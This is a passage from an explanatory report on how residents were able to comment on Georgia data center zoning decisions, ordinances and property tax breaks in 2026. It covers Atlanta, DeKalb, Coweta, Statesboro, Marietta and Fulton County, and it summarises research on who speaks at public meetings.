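Residents seemed to have no further part in the formal discussion. Alex Dileo, an opponent, told Atlanta Community Press Collective that state rules no longer let her speak directly about the ordinance to the committee or the full council. She had noticed differences between the staff report and Digital Realty's information, and said city officials had given her little clarification. She now had to rely on council members to ask about them. On August 3, a dozen residents spoke to the council against data centers without naming the project (Abusaid, 2026, *Amid data center pushback, Atlanta council debates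 new task force*).

State law doesn't prevent Atlanta's council from holding its own hearing, but the council would have to give notice. Officials may worry that comments on the ordinance at an ordinary meeting would amount to a hearing without notice. Lewis told Capital B Atlanta that discussing the legislation "could be seen as a public hearing."

Atlanta gives neighbors several chances to speak early in the process, but the people who hear them then can only make recommendations. South Fulton residents can address their council. If the West End ordinance comes back after a long delay, opponents could argue under *Hoechstetter* that the July hearing is too old or that the council lacks an adequate record of it.

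The committee planned to return to the ordinance on August 10. It was still on hold, according to reports from earlier that month, and Digital Realty intended to bring it back "at the appropriate time."

### Atlanta's proposed task force

The opposition in the West End also led to a proposal for a citywide task force, which Council member Kelsea Bond and five colleagues introduced on August 3, 2026. The task force would hold at least six meetings and two public hearings, then report to the mayor and council within 90 days.

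The council's utilities committee approved a 23-member version of the task force, which would study electricity and water costs, noise, grid capacity and effects on neighborhoods, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta utilities committee approves data center task force*. On August 17, the full council sent the resolution back to committee because members worried about duplicating the work of a new data center strategy group, Rough Draft Atlanta reported. City staff had announced just before the meeting that Dickens was creating the group.

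Atlanta's leaders were considering strict new regulations and an end to tax incentives for data centers, according to *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns* (Proctor, 2026).

The task force resembles the idea residents discussed in South Fulton that November, but would cover only Atlanta. Its hearings would let people comment on general rules without first learning of a particular project. They wouldn't replace a hearing on the West End site, and the council could ignore the task force's report.

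### DeKalb County: a year of changing drafts

DeKalb County had no rules for data centers on its unincorporated land, so in 2025 planning staff drafted a text amendment to create them. Five community councils, which advise the county on zoning, reviewed the draft before the planning commission did. People could also submit comments online, and staff promised to answer common ones publicly.

The community councils did not like the first version. DeKalb County (2025) reported their August votes, and a later DeKalb County staff report (2025) gives the October results.

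| Community council | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defer, 6–0 | Approve, 6–0 |
| 2 | Defer, 8–0 | Defer, 9–0 |
| 3 | Defer, 10–0 | Defer, 5–3 |
| 4 | Deny, 6–1, one abstention | Defer, 8–0 |
| 5 | Deny, 8–0 | Defer, 6–0 |

In August, the third council wanted better protection from noise and no data centers near homes. It also suggested requiring solar power and rainwater collection. The fourth council thought the draft didn't regulate data centers enough. On September 9, the planning commission voted 9–0 to postpone the amendment until November. In October, a majority of the third council voted for another delay because they did not have a final draft to review.

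The draft kept changing on whether a data center would need a public hearing. In November 2025, DeKalb County (2025) proposed to allow medium-sized data centers by right in both industrial districts. The January 2026 version would also have let some of the largest ones avoid the special use permit. By June, the county had reversed direction. Apart from very small data centers serving offices, the last draft allowed them by right only if they were under 20,000 square feet and in an industrial district. Anything larger would have needed a special use permit.

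Other protections became stronger too. The July 2025 draft from DeKalb County (2025) required a 75-foot buffer beside non-industrial property, with a seven-foot wall or fence. The final version required 100 feet and an eight-foot wall for the two largest classes of data center, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*. It called for closed-loop cooling or another system that used less water. Every application needed eight plans or studies, including a noise assessment, a water plan, an energy plan and a transmission line assessment.

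These changes suggest that a year of comments and revisions gave residents a better draft, though the documents don't show which comments led to which changes. The revisions also made the proposal hard to follow, because even the size classes changed. A 50,000-square-foot building was "major" in July 2025 and "medium" in the final version.

### The vote on June 23, 2026

DeKalb County published the fourth draft of its data center amendment less than a week before commissioners met on June 23. *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026) reports that at least a dozen residents spoke against it and none in favor. Several said they had not had time to read it. Gina Mangham, an attorney who organizes against data centers in DeKalb, told commissioners, "You want our comments on something that we haven't seen."

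Accounts of the draft's requirements conflict. Williams reports that it increased the minimum distance between homes and data centers from 500 feet to 750, but the county's summary gives 500 feet from residential land and 750 feet from parks and trails.

Commissioners first voted to put off their decision until August 11, so anyone who left after that vote would have expected another seven weeks to study the draft. Late that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick moved to reconsider, and the commission unanimously denied the amendment. Davis Johnson said that she and the public wanted it denied. Patrick gave no explanation.

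DeKalb County's page confirms that the rules were denied, although a law firm's article describes the county as having adopted them. The page adds that staff hope later regulations will build on their work. According to Dukes (2026), in *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*, commissioners had already extended the county's moratorium to September 30, and after the vote local officials urged residents to keep attending meetings.

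Many of the speakers wanted no data centers in DeKalb at all, so for them a denial was the right result, but other residents may have lost some say over future projects. Earlier in the day, three commissioners had supported amending the code because it didn't mention data centers. One of them, LaDena Bolton, argued that the county had to define data centers before it could refuse them. In fact, officials can treat a use the code doesn't mention as forbidden, as Griffin's did, but they can also decide that the code already allows it by right. If the moratorium ended without new rules, residents could therefore have less say over the next project than the rejected draft would have given them.

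DeKalb held more public meetings on its amendment than state law required, but people were still asking for the final text on the day of the vote. Requiring a draft to be public for 30 days before a vote, and restarting that period after any major change, would have addressed that complaint better than another meeting. It would also cause delays, including to protections that residents want.

### Rules elsewhere in Georgia

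Most Georgia counties have no rules written specifically for data centers. Thompson Hine counted 34 counties that had drafted such rules by June 2026, about a fifth of the state's 159, and drafted rules aren't necessarily in force, as DeKalb shows. The count doesn't cover how many places require a special use permit, a community meeting or an impact study. Those requirements vary considerably, as two college towns outside metro Atlanta show.

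In Statesboro, west of Savannah, the council approved an ordinance by 3 to 1 after several residents spoke against it. The ordinance requires a special permit for any data center, closed-loop cooling, and a report showing economic benefits for the community. It also requires sound testing, with a limit of roughly 50 decibels at the property line, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*.

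Statesboro's city council held a first hearing in May and sent the draft ordinance back to staff, who removed a category for 200-acre data centers and restored a 50-acre limit. City manager Charles Penny stressed that the ordinance allowed no data centers by right, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*. No developer had proposed a specific project, so residents could discuss the rules before anyone had invested money in a site.

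Athens-Clarke County, east of Atlanta, held ten hours of meetings on its proposed data center rules before March 2026. The proposals included closed-loop cooling and, for data centers above five megawatts, on-site clean energy. As in DeKalb, many people wanted stricter rules or a complete ban, and in March officials postponed their decision.

Athens commissioners adopted the rules on April 7 and immediately told the planning commission to draft more, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The additions would cover energy and water plans, limits on size and clustering, and a setback of at least 500 feet from any property line. Athens therefore had some rules in force while it worked on the residents' remaining objections. DeKalb's commissioners could have done the same in June, but only by approving a draft that no resident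 at the meeting had supported and that several had not had time to read.

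## Do public comments change what officials decide?

Public comments sometimes change what officials decide. In 2026, Georgia officials refused some data centers after residents objected and attached conditions to others, so a data center is not always the "done deal" that community organizer Wanda Mosley described. Officials also approved several very large data centers despite organized opposition.

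### Contested decisions of 2026

The table lists nine disputed projects with a known outcome. Forsyth, Statesboro and Effingham County are outside metro Atlanta.

| Place and project | Size | Opposition | Outcome and known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Forsyth, technology campus | "Hyperscale" campus on timberland | Many residents and the city's planning board | Rezoning approved in early February |
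| Coweta County, Project Sail | $17 billion, 829 acres, about 900 megawatts | Nearly 8,000 signatures | Rezoning approved 3–2 on April 7, with limits on buildings, traffic improvements and a site restoration plan |
| Douglas County, near Interstate 20 | One data center | Packed meeting, with speakers on both sides | Permit denied 4–1 in July |
| Marietta, Prime Storage | 18 megawatts, in part of a 90,000-square-foot building | Crowd too large for the council chamber | Postponed 7–0 on July 8; approved 5–2 on August 12, with noise and monitoring conditions |
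| Lovejoy | $1 billion | Months of objections | Developer withdrew in August; city had banned new data centers by October |
| Statesboro, Burkhalter Road | $1.2 billion over ten years, 230,000 square feet | About 100 protesters | Rezoning approved 3–2 on August 18; special use permit still needed |
| Coweta County, Project Oak | Site with a limit of 2.1 million square feet, which the developer wanted to raise | Concerns from nearby residents | Change of zoning conditions denied unanimously in late August |
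| Kingston, Bartow County | $1 billion, 560 acres, 350,000 square feet | Some residents | Approved in early November |
| Effingham County, OpenAI | $20 billion | Residents with protest signs | Site plan approved unanimously on November 17 |

These are known cases, not a representative sample, so the share of approvals is not a reliable estimate of the odds that residents who oppose a project will lose. News outlets mostly cover zoning cases that people are fighting over, so the list leaves out quiet approvals. It also leaves out projects that developers dropped after a discouraging first conversation with planners or neighbors, and by-right projects that never came to a vote.

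Douglas County's figures illustrate how headlines about single decisions can miss many other projects. WSB-TV's *Permit denied for new data center proposed near I-20 in Douglas County* (2026) reports that people in the chamber cheered when commissioners rejected one data center. At the time, the county already had eight data center buildings in operation, six under construction and eleven under permit review, totaling about 8.9 million square feet. A fairer count would start from the state's list of Development of Regional Impact reviews, which should now include most large data centers, and follow every project to an outcome.

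Even a complete count would not show whether public comments changed officials' decisions. A badly sited project is more likely to draw a crowd and more likely to be rejected, so commissioners might have rejected it even if no one had come. The best evidence comes from cases where officials explained their votes or changed something that residents had complained about.

### Project Sail

Residents of Coweta County had more time to organize than most. Project Sail became public on December 31, 2024, in a filing for state infrastructure review, and commissioners did not vote until April 7, 2026. The project would put nine buildings, with about 4.3 million square feet of floor space, on wooded land that the county's long-term plan set aside for rural conservation. Citizens for Rural Coweta gathered nearly 8,000 signatures against the project and raised more than $25,000, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution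 reported.

The opponents lost by one vote. Chairman Bill McKenzie moved to deny the rezoning because it did not fit the county's land use plan, and Bob Blackburn supported him, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Commissioners Approve Project Sail Data Center in 3–2 Vote*. After that motion failed, Al Smith, Jeff Fisher and John Reidelbach voted to approve. Smith called the decision a "no-brainer." Reidelbach said it was one of his hardest on the board and that he had visited data centers and talked to experts.

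The approval limits the number and size of the buildings and requires traffic improvements. The developer, Prologis, is to develop about 20 percent of the land and leave the rest as buffer and green space. It must also provide a plan for dismantling the campus and restoring the site if it lies dormant for more than a year, although the details were still unsettled. Residents' pressure probably contributed to some of these conditions, but the published accounts don't trace any of them to public comments.

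Fisher has explained a contested data center vote more fully than any other Georgia official. In The Citizen's *Why Jeff Fisher Voted for the Project Sail Data Center*, he said he opposed the project for about the first six months, then changed his mind after visiting the area and looking at its power plant, rail access and abandoned textile sites. He ranked revenue "number one" among his reasons, estimating that the finished campus could bring the county and its schools more than $100 million a year in property taxes.

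The opposition also affected Fisher's decision, but not in the way its members hoped. He came to believe that the group would fight data centers "even in the industrial areas," and that refusing this one would therefore lose the county the revenue without leading to an easier project elsewhere. But Steve Swope, one of the group's leaders, had told commissioners that a site already zoned for industry would probably have met less resistance.

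### The same board refuses Project Oak

About four months later, the same five commissioners unanimously rejected a data center on industrial land. The county had zoned the Project Oak site, off Walt Sanders Road, for industry in 2024 but limited it to 2.1 million square feet of offices and warehouses. The developer wanted permission for data centers and more floor space.

Fisher wrote that before voting he had studied the proposal and considered what both the developer and the neighbors told him, according to The Citizen's *Fisher Explains Vote Against Project Oak Data Center*. He wasn't convinced the county should change conditions it had set so recently. This is some of the better evidence that comments matter, because an official who supports data centers said he had weighed the neighbors' concerns. But he did not identify those concerns or say they had decided his vote.

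Swope wanted data centers on industrial land, but the board approved one on conservation land and refused one on industrial land. Commissioners may have had good reasons in each case, since they had promised Project Oak's neighbors offices and warehouses only two years earlier. Still, a resident comparing the two decisions would learn little about which arguments succeed in Coweta.

### Coweta's voters get a say in January

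After losing the vote, Project Sail's opponents turned to a rarely used part of the Georgia Constitution that lets citizens put a county government's decision on the ballot. In a county of more than 50,000 people, they need signatures from 10 percent of the voters registered for the last general election. That was 10,971 people in Coweta. By November 20, election officials had checked 11,551 signatures and accepted 11,065, only 94 more than necessary, with others still to check, according to White-Stevens (2026), in *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*

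On November 23, Probate Judge Carrie Markham ordered a special election for January 12, 2027. She dismissed an objection from Atlas Development, the company that first proposed the campus, because such parties have no standing to object in probate court under a 2023 state supreme court decision. Voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and whether to ban data centers throughout unincorporated Coweta, even on industrial land, so Fisher's prediction about industrial areas looks at least partly right.

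Hansen (2026) reports in *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* that the referendum will be the first time any Georgia voters decide directly on data centers. He calls the petition a last resort for other communities and says the signature requirement is hard to meet. The county commission expects the result to face "legal questions and challenges."

### Statesboro: one vote for the rules, another for the site

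In Statesboro, residents had more influence over the city's general rules than over the first data center to use them. When the council discussed its draft ordinance in May 2026, Mayor Jonathan McCollar said that every comment had come from someone who wanted stricter limits and that the revisions were moving in that direction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council to hold second public hearing on downscaled data centers law*. Council member Shari Barr worried that people had not had enough time to read the changes. The council held another hearing before adopting the ordinance in June.

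Residents may not have known that officials already had a project in mind. *Burkhalter data center forecast, by DABC-ordered study, to bring $1.2B investment* (Statesboro Herald, 2026) reports that city officials had known of the Burkhalter Road proposal since May or earlier. People at the hearings could speak about data centers in general, but neighbors of the 27-acre site might have had much more to say if they had known about the proposal.

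Statesboro's planning commission voted 5–1 on August 4 to recommend rezoning the Burkhalter Road site for a data center, with conditions, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro city planning board recommends zoning change for Burkhalter Rd. data center* (2026). Two weeks later, about 100 people protested outside City Hall, and there was standing room only inside. The council split 2–2, and Mayor McCollar broke the tie in favor of the developer, 4AM Development, according to the Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). The Herald's *'Vote them out'* (2026) reports that protesters chanted that phrase after the vote.

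The project still needs a special use permit. City manager Charles Penny said officials won't consider one until they know who will use the building, according to Statesboro Herald's *Penny* (2026). Residents should then be able to ask about a specific company at the next hearing, which they couldn't do in August. However, a council that has already rezoned land for a data center may find it awkward to refuse the permit. In September, eleven residents and a nonprofit group asked a court to reverse the rezoning, according to Statesboro Herald's *Eleven citizens and nonprofit group file legal challenge to Statesboro data center* (2026).

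### Marietta: a delay, then an approval

The clearest case of a project that changed between its first hearing and its approval is in Marietta, in Cobb County northwest of Atlanta. Prime Storage, a self-storage company, wanted to put an 18-megawatt data center in about 40 percent of its existing building at 1155 Powers Ferry Place. The site was in a retail district, so the company asked the city to allow a "data infrastructure facility" there as an additional use, according to the City of Marietta's *Rezoning Application Analysis* (2026). The planning commission voted 4–3 to support the request, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Proposed data center on Powers Ferry Place in Marietta faces backlash* (2026).

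On July 8, so many people came to the Marietta City Council's hearing on a proposed data center that some had to watch through the windows. Speakers talked mostly about pollution, including noise. The company offered a 10-foot sound fence, enclosed generators, closed-loop cooling, and limits of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night. Council member Cheryl Richardson said she needed to hear from a sound engineer first, and the council voted 7–0 to postpone its decision. She told the cheering crowd not to take the delay as a vote against the project, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026).

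Taylor Arnold, an activist who opposed the data center, called the delay "pandering" and expected the council to approve the project in August. The council did so on August 12, voting 5–2 after more than two hours of comments, according to East Cobb News' *Marietta City Council approves data center off Delk Road*. The delay was still of some use, because the approval requires constant monitoring, quieter coolers and generators, an independent sound study, and a promise not to build data centers at the company's other Marietta sites.

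The council made the sound study a condition of approval, so it decided before it had the evidence Richardson had asked for. The existing study did not cover several backup generators running at once. Parks Huff, the company's attorney, replied that this had happened only twice in the past couple of years at an adjacent data center, for a few hours. Richardson was not satisfied and voted no, as did Daniel Gaddis.

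The company's position on electricity also changed. In July another of its representatives, former state senator Chuck Clay, said the company was ready to buy power from Marietta's utility and would generate millions of dollars for the city. In August Huff offered not to connect to the city's water or electricity. That would address some residents' fears about their utilities, but it would also remove the income Clay had described. East Cobb News doesn't list the offer among the conditions the council adopted.

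Within days of the vote, council members were receiving threats, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city council members receive threats after approving controversial data center* (2026). Threats are indefensible, and they also hurt the many opponents who had only lined up to speak, because they give officials a reason to limit contact with the public. In November the council unanimously extended its pause on other data centers through 2027. Members had heard residents' concerns about data centers and about how the city had handled the discussions, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). Although residents did not stop the data center they had come to oppose, they may have helped prevent others.

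### A refusal in Douglas County and a withdrawal in Lovejoy

Douglas County commissioners heard from both sides before voting 4–1 against a data center in July. One resident spoke of sacrificing natural resources and neighborhoods. Another supported the project because the county needed money and the resident didn't want higher taxes. After the vote, Commissioner Mark Alcarez warned that the county was 25 years behind on its roads and had to find a way to pay for them. WSB-TV's report doesn't give the majority's reasons, so it's hard to know how much the comments counted. The commissioners may also have decided that the county had enough data centers, since 14 buildings were already operating or under construction.

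A data center proposal in Lovejoy, a small city in Clayton County, ended without a vote. The developer withdrew its permit application in August, and the landowner returned to an earlier plan for housing. Mayor Marci Fluellyn noted that many residents had attended meetings and asked questions over several months, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). The city's statement did not include the developer's reason. Public opposition probably contributed, because it makes a refusal more likely and a delay more expensive, but projects also fail for lack of power or money.

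Lovejoy then changed its zoning code to prohibit all new data centers, ten months after it had seemed about to get its first one. Hansen (2026), in *How one Georgia city went from considering a data center to banning*, attributes the change to the backlash. The ban went well beyond the refusal that residents needed to stop the first project, because it also applies to every other developer, including one with a quieter building on a better site.

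### Small cities and large budgets

Tax revenue can outweigh a great deal of opposition, including neighbors' complaints about noise, especially in a small city. Kingston, in Bartow County northwest of Atlanta, has just over 700 people. The developer of a data center there promises at least $2 million a year in taxes and fees, about twice the city's budget, and 50 to 100 permanent jobs. The project won approval in the first week of November, according to WSB-TV's *Billion-dollar Bartow County data center plan sparks pushback from residents* (2026).

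In Forsyth, between Atlanta and Macon, city leaders approved the rezoning for a data center against the advice of their own planning board, according to *The city of Forsyth approves data center* (Blankenship, 2026). Supporters said it could bring in five times the current tax revenue. Effingham County's commissioners had less room to refuse OpenAI's site plan because the zoning already allowed data centers. They approved it unanimously in front of residents holding signs, the Statesboro Herald reported.

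Paulding County's dispute has no reported outcome. The residents who packed the commission meeting in June 2026 had just learned of "Technology Park Overlay Districts," which add rules on top of the existing zoning. Shannon Utz, a neighbor, told WSB-TV that people next to a property being rezoned usually get a certified letter, but that nobody had known about the overlay. Commissioner Sandy Kaecher answered that the county had begun sharing information about data centers a year and a half earlier. Both could be right, since residents said the information was buried in public meetings and documents. Some hoped to force a referendum, as Coweta's residents later did.

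### The argument over what a hearing is for

Officials who approve an unpopular project often say that a hearing is not a vote but a way to collect facts and arguments, which commissioners should judge on their quality. "What happens if all 8,000 of those people are incorrect?" Fisher asked about the petition against Project Sail. He said he would side with a single person who had the better case over everyone else. State law is closer to Fisher's view than to his critics', because it guarantees residents a chance to be heard but doesn't require officials to follow the majority.

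After Atlanta's NPU-V voted against a change that would allow a data center in Adair Park, *City Council must uphold commitment to data center ban in Atlanta* (2026), an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, argued that in a just world the will of the people would have been enough. Under that standard, the outcome would depend on turnout on one Monday night, which is a poor way to decide anyone's property rights, including the residents' own.

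Residents can reasonably answer that they can't supply good evidence without good information. In Marietta, a man shouted a question about four pages of the application that the city had completely blacked out, and nobody answered him. Fisher asked opponents for a study conclusively proving that data centers lower property values. Few neighbors could produce one in a few weeks, and a developer is far better able to pay for research. Fisher says he challenged developers' figures too. But the first estimate of Project Sail's local taxes, more than $1 billion a year, was about ten times too high, and newspaper reporting exposed the mistake.

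Coweta's opponents also argued that heavy industry contradicted the county's plan for rural conservation, and two of the five commissioners agreed. Fisher replied that the plan was written without data centers in mind, and that the site met its requirements because it touched an area marked for employment. The hearing served its purpose by putting this disagreement about evidence before the commissioners who would vote.

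The landowner's case is easy to overlook because he is one person in a crowded room. Fisher said the owner of the Project Sail land had held it for more than 30 years and that it was his "401(k)," or retirement savings. Neighbors have not paid for the trees they enjoy looking at, and Fisher suggested they can buy the land if they want it to stay empty. He also doubted that rejecting the project would keep it that way, since earlier plans for the site had included 585 homes.

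Neighbors respond that the owner already has the rights that came with rural zoning and is asking for new ones. If the county grants them, the land may become much more valuable while nearby homeowners bear the noise and traffic. In WABE's *Data centers face pushback amid utility consumption in south metro Atlanta*, Robert Lytten, who lives near the site, and other opponents said that new power lines threatened more than 25 homes with compulsory purchase. Prologis says that its campus needs no new lines across the county and that Georgia Power's transmission project is separate. Either way, an owner isn't automatically entitled to a rezoning, although public opposition can't cancel the rights the owner already has. Georgia's courts have their own test for when a refusal to rezone goes too far.

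Fisher also said that voters can use elections to remove commissioners who make bad decisions, but can't hold a commissioner's vote "hostage" in the meantime. Smith said he would stake his political career on Project Sail. This is a fair description of representative government, and an official who always followed the largest crowd would do little for people who couldn't attend.

But elections are a slow and indirect way to undo a rezoning. Fisher won his seat in 2024, so if he serves an ordinary four-year term, voters can't replace him at a regular election until 2028. By then the forest may be gone, and a new commission can't easily take back zoning that a developer has relied on. Some neighbors of the Marietta site can't vote in city elections because they live in subdivisions outside the city limits. Coweta's referendum gives voters a more direct check, but its organizers had to collect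 more than 11,000 signatures to get it.

Finally, officials can doubt whether the people at a hearing represent everyone else, since few people without a strong opinion attend. In Coweta, most supporters who spoke worked in construction, development or real estate. In Marietta, much of the organized opposition came from local branches of the Democratic Socialists of America and from Democratic Party groups, while the Cobb Chamber of Commerce supported the project. Opponents can answer that the wider public seems to agree with them, since 61 percent of likely voters in the October AJC poll opposed building more data centers in Georgia. A statewide poll doesn't show what Marietta residents think of one 18-megawatt project, but it makes the opponents at a hearing harder to dismiss as a fringe.

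### What research on public meetings has found

Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick collected minutes from planning and zoning board meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. They recorded who spoke between 2015 and 2017 about proposals for more than one home, noted each speaker's position, and matched the names to voter records.

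The speakers were older than their neighbors, more often men, and more likely to own their homes, to have lived in town a long time and to vote in local elections. About 63 percent opposed the proposed housing, about 15 percent supported it, and the rest were neutral. By contrast, 58 percent of Massachusetts voters in a 2010 referendum chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The meetings therefore gave officials a misleading idea of public opinion.

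Property ownership seems to be part of the reason that people who comment at public meetings are unrepresentative. In *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?* (2020), Jesse Yoder linked property deeds in California and Texas to records of voting, political donations and comments at city council meetings, and found that people became more politically active after they bought property. Putting meetings online doesn't seem to solve the problem. Einstein, Glick, Godinez Puig and colleagues studied Massachusetts again in *Still Muted* (2023) and found that the people who spoke at virtual meetings during the pandemic were still unrepresentative.

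These studies examine who speaks, but it is harder to show that speaking changes votes. Alexander Sahn's *Public Comment and Public Policy* (2024) examined more than two decades of hearings before San Francisco's planning commission and found that its decisions tended to follow the comments. We would expect this if commissioners listen, but some of the pattern could also arise because weak projects attract more opponents. The Georgia cases have the same problem.

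Housing studies are an imperfect guide to data centers. Many of the people who would benefit from new apartments don't live in the town yet and can't come to the meeting, so the crowd leans heavily toward opposition. The people who benefit from a data center are easier to assemble. Paving contractors and chambers of commerce spoke in Coweta and Marietta, and the developer could afford lawyers and engineers. Opponents of data centers also seem to have majority support, unlike the Massachusetts speakers, who disagreed with most voters.

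The findings on age, homeownership and free time are more likely to carry over to data center hearings, because they concern how hard it is to attend any meeting. Whether the hearing is about apartments or a data center, a retired homeowner can wait two hours to speak more easily than a tenant who works nights. The Marietta site has apartment buildings nearby, and it would be useful to know how many of their residents spoke. There appears to be no study that matches speakers at data center hearings to voter or property records, as the Massachusetts researchers did.

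Coweta's special election will help show whether voters agree with the people who packed the hearings. A large majority for repeal would make it hard to argue that the opponents were an unrepresentative few, while a defeat would strengthen Fisher's case for discounting the petition. The comparison will be imperfect because turnout may be low in January, and a voter who dislikes Project Sail might hesitate to support a measure that also aims to ban every future data center in unincorporated Coweta.

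## Can the public speak on tax breaks, power and water?

Residents can comment on local tax breaks, power and water, but usually at separate meetings and often to officials who cannot stop the data center itself. There is no local hearing on the state sales tax exemption, because any project that meets the conditions in the statute qualifies.

### How a development authority lowers a tax bill

A Georgia county can't simply excuse one company from property tax, because the state constitution requires uniform taxation and forbids gifts of public property. Development authorities get around this with an arrangement called "bonds for title." McRae (2018), in *How Georgia "Abates" Property Taxes*, describes how it works:

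1. The company transfers legal title to the project to the authority, which pays no property tax.
2. The authority issues a bond to the company to pay for the project. The company is both the seller and the lender, so no cash has to change hands.
3. The authority leases the project back to the company. The rent equals the payments due on the bond, so the company again owes the money to itself.
4. Once the bond ends, the company can buy the title back for $1, and the tax savings stop.

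The company controls the property throughout. It saves money because the lease carries either no property tax or a reduced tax on a negotiated schedule. The schedule usually starts with a low taxable value and raises it each year, most often over ten years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). For example, a project that would normally owe $10 million a year might pay 50 percent of that in the first year and five points more each year after. Over the decade it would pay $72.5 million and save $27.5 million.

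City councils and county commissions appoint the seven to nine directors of their development authorities, according to the statute on FindLaw (2024). Voters therefore can't remove a director themselves. The directors must be taxpayers who live in the city or county, and no more than one can also be a member of the council or commission, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

Any loss from a tax break falls on the schools, county and city that would have collected the tax. The Development Authority of Fulton County, also called Develop Fulton, doesn't bear that loss, and it earns fees from the deals it approves. The public loses money if the company would have come without the tax break. If the company would have gone elsewhere, local governments gain whatever reduced tax it pays.

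### The $75 million tax break in Union City

In June 2024, Develop Fulton considered a $75 million, ten-year tax break for the Microsoft data center in Union City. The day before the vote, the agenda called the project "Project Steamboat," and the developer had still not been named, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fulton board to consider $75M tax break for gigantic data center* (2024). Nobody mentioned Microsoft at the meeting, although the company owned the land and confirmed to the newspaper that it would use the building.

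The board met at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, June 25. Todd Workman, an adviser to the developer EdgeConneX, said the company was considering three other sites. He put the extra cost of building in Union City at about $93.5 million, according to the Development Authority of Fulton County's *Minutes* (2024). He said that refusing the tax break would weigh heavily in the decision, but he wouldn't say that the project would definitely leave without it.

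Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development agency, thought Microsoft would probably build in Union City anyway. It had already bought the site at a price that reflected the difficult land. Data Center Frontier's *Details Emerge On Microsoft’s $1.8 Billion Investment In Atlanta Data Centers* reports that Microsoft paid $53.5 million for it in April. The purchase is good evidence that Microsoft was serious about Union City, but it doesn't prove the company would have stayed. The land cost only about 3 percent of the planned $1.84 billion investment, so Microsoft could have afforded to leave it empty.

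The authority estimated that local governments would still collect $198 million from the project over the decade, about 27 percent less than the $273 million they would have collected without the tax break. It also expected 400 to 600 temporary construction jobs and 50 permanent jobs, which works out to $1.5 million in tax savings per permanent job. Board treasurer Mike Bodker argued that the community would benefit from the first day, unless one believed that a similar or better project would come anyway.

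Residents had emailed the board to say the project would create few jobs, strain the grid and take money from schools. Nobody read their comments aloud at the meeting. When the vice chairman asked about taking more time to work out community benefits, Union City's mayor, Vince Williams, said any delay would hurt the project. The board then voted 5–3 in favor.

In that vote, the board approved only a letter of inducement, a conditional statement that it intended to go ahead, though reports often describe the vote as granting the tax break. EdgeConneX had to commit to finishing all three buildings by 2032 and define its community benefits before a final vote on the bonds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the project eventually received its $75 million tax break from Union City's development authority instead. A resident who had followed the Fulton board for two years could have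 missed that decision.

### Two newspaper notices and a judge

Develop Fulton now sets aside up to 30 minutes for public comments at its meetings, with three minutes per speaker. Speakers must email their name and topic before 9 a.m. on the day of the meeting and then appear in person or online, according to the Development Authority of Fulton County's *Public Comment Procedures* (2022), which the board amended in March 2024.

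Local practice varies, so other authorities may do more or less. McRae's *Bonds for Title” “Abatement” Implications for a Finance Officer* describes a sample process in which the school board discusses the project and the authority reviews a study of the project's effect on public finances. Those steps would help residents judge a deal.

A superior court judge must also approve, or "validate," the bonds. The court clerk publishes a notice in the county's official newspaper once in each of the two weeks before the week of the hearing, according to Justia's *Notice of hearing on validation* (2010). The first notice could therefore come little more than a week before the hearing. The company can use a code name when the board votes on the inducement and while lawyers draft the documents, but its real name must appear later.

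FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 36. Local Government § 36-82-77* (2024) lets any Georgia citizen who lives in the area of the government body issuing the bonds join the case as a party, which is a stronger right than three minutes of public comment. Residents must join by the time set for the hearing, and only a party can appeal, so anyone who learns of the case afterwards can do neither.

The choice of authority may also affect who can take part. Read literally, the statute would let any citizen living in Fulton County join a case about Develop Fulton's bonds, but only Union City residents could join one about Union City's bonds. A homeowner across the city line in South Fulton would have no right to join the Union City case, even though the deal affects county and school taxes that she also pays.

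Judges have limited room to reject bonds on the grounds that a deal looks unwise. A superior court judge refused to validate bonds for a factory for Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, partly because of doubts about the project's economic feasibility and the cost of local infrastructure. In April 2023 the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed those findings and upheld only the judge's finding on the legal nature of Rivian's interest in the equipment, according to McRae. An opponent would do better to look for a legal defect in the lease than to argue that the county is giving away too much.

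### When opposition has stopped a tax break

Public pressure has worked better before the final vote. Hansen (2026) reports in *Fulton leaders to development authorities* that the data center company QTS withdrew its request to Develop Fulton for a $45 million tax break after a public outcry. QTS's expansion was already underway, so it was hard to argue that the project depended on the money.

In August 2026 the Fulton County Commission unanimously opposed new property tax breaks for data centers. Its resolution covers every development authority in the county but doesn't bind any of them. Develop Fulton's directors still have reason to heed it, because the commission appoints them.

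Microsoft also changed its position in January 2026, when it promised to stop seeking local property tax breaks. By August it was working to cancel existing ones in East Point, Palmetto and Douglasville. The Palmetto break was worth an estimated $14.6 million over ten years and the East Point one $17.1 million, though both were already partway through their terms. Union City's much larger tax break will remain because it belongs to a project where Microsoft leases space from EdgeConneX.

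Commissioner Bridget Thorne took Microsoft's decision as proof that technology companies would come to Georgia without local help. The decision does weaken the case for new tax breaks, but a company that has faced a public backlash since 2024 may now be willing to pay tax that it would have bargained over then.

### The state sales tax exemption

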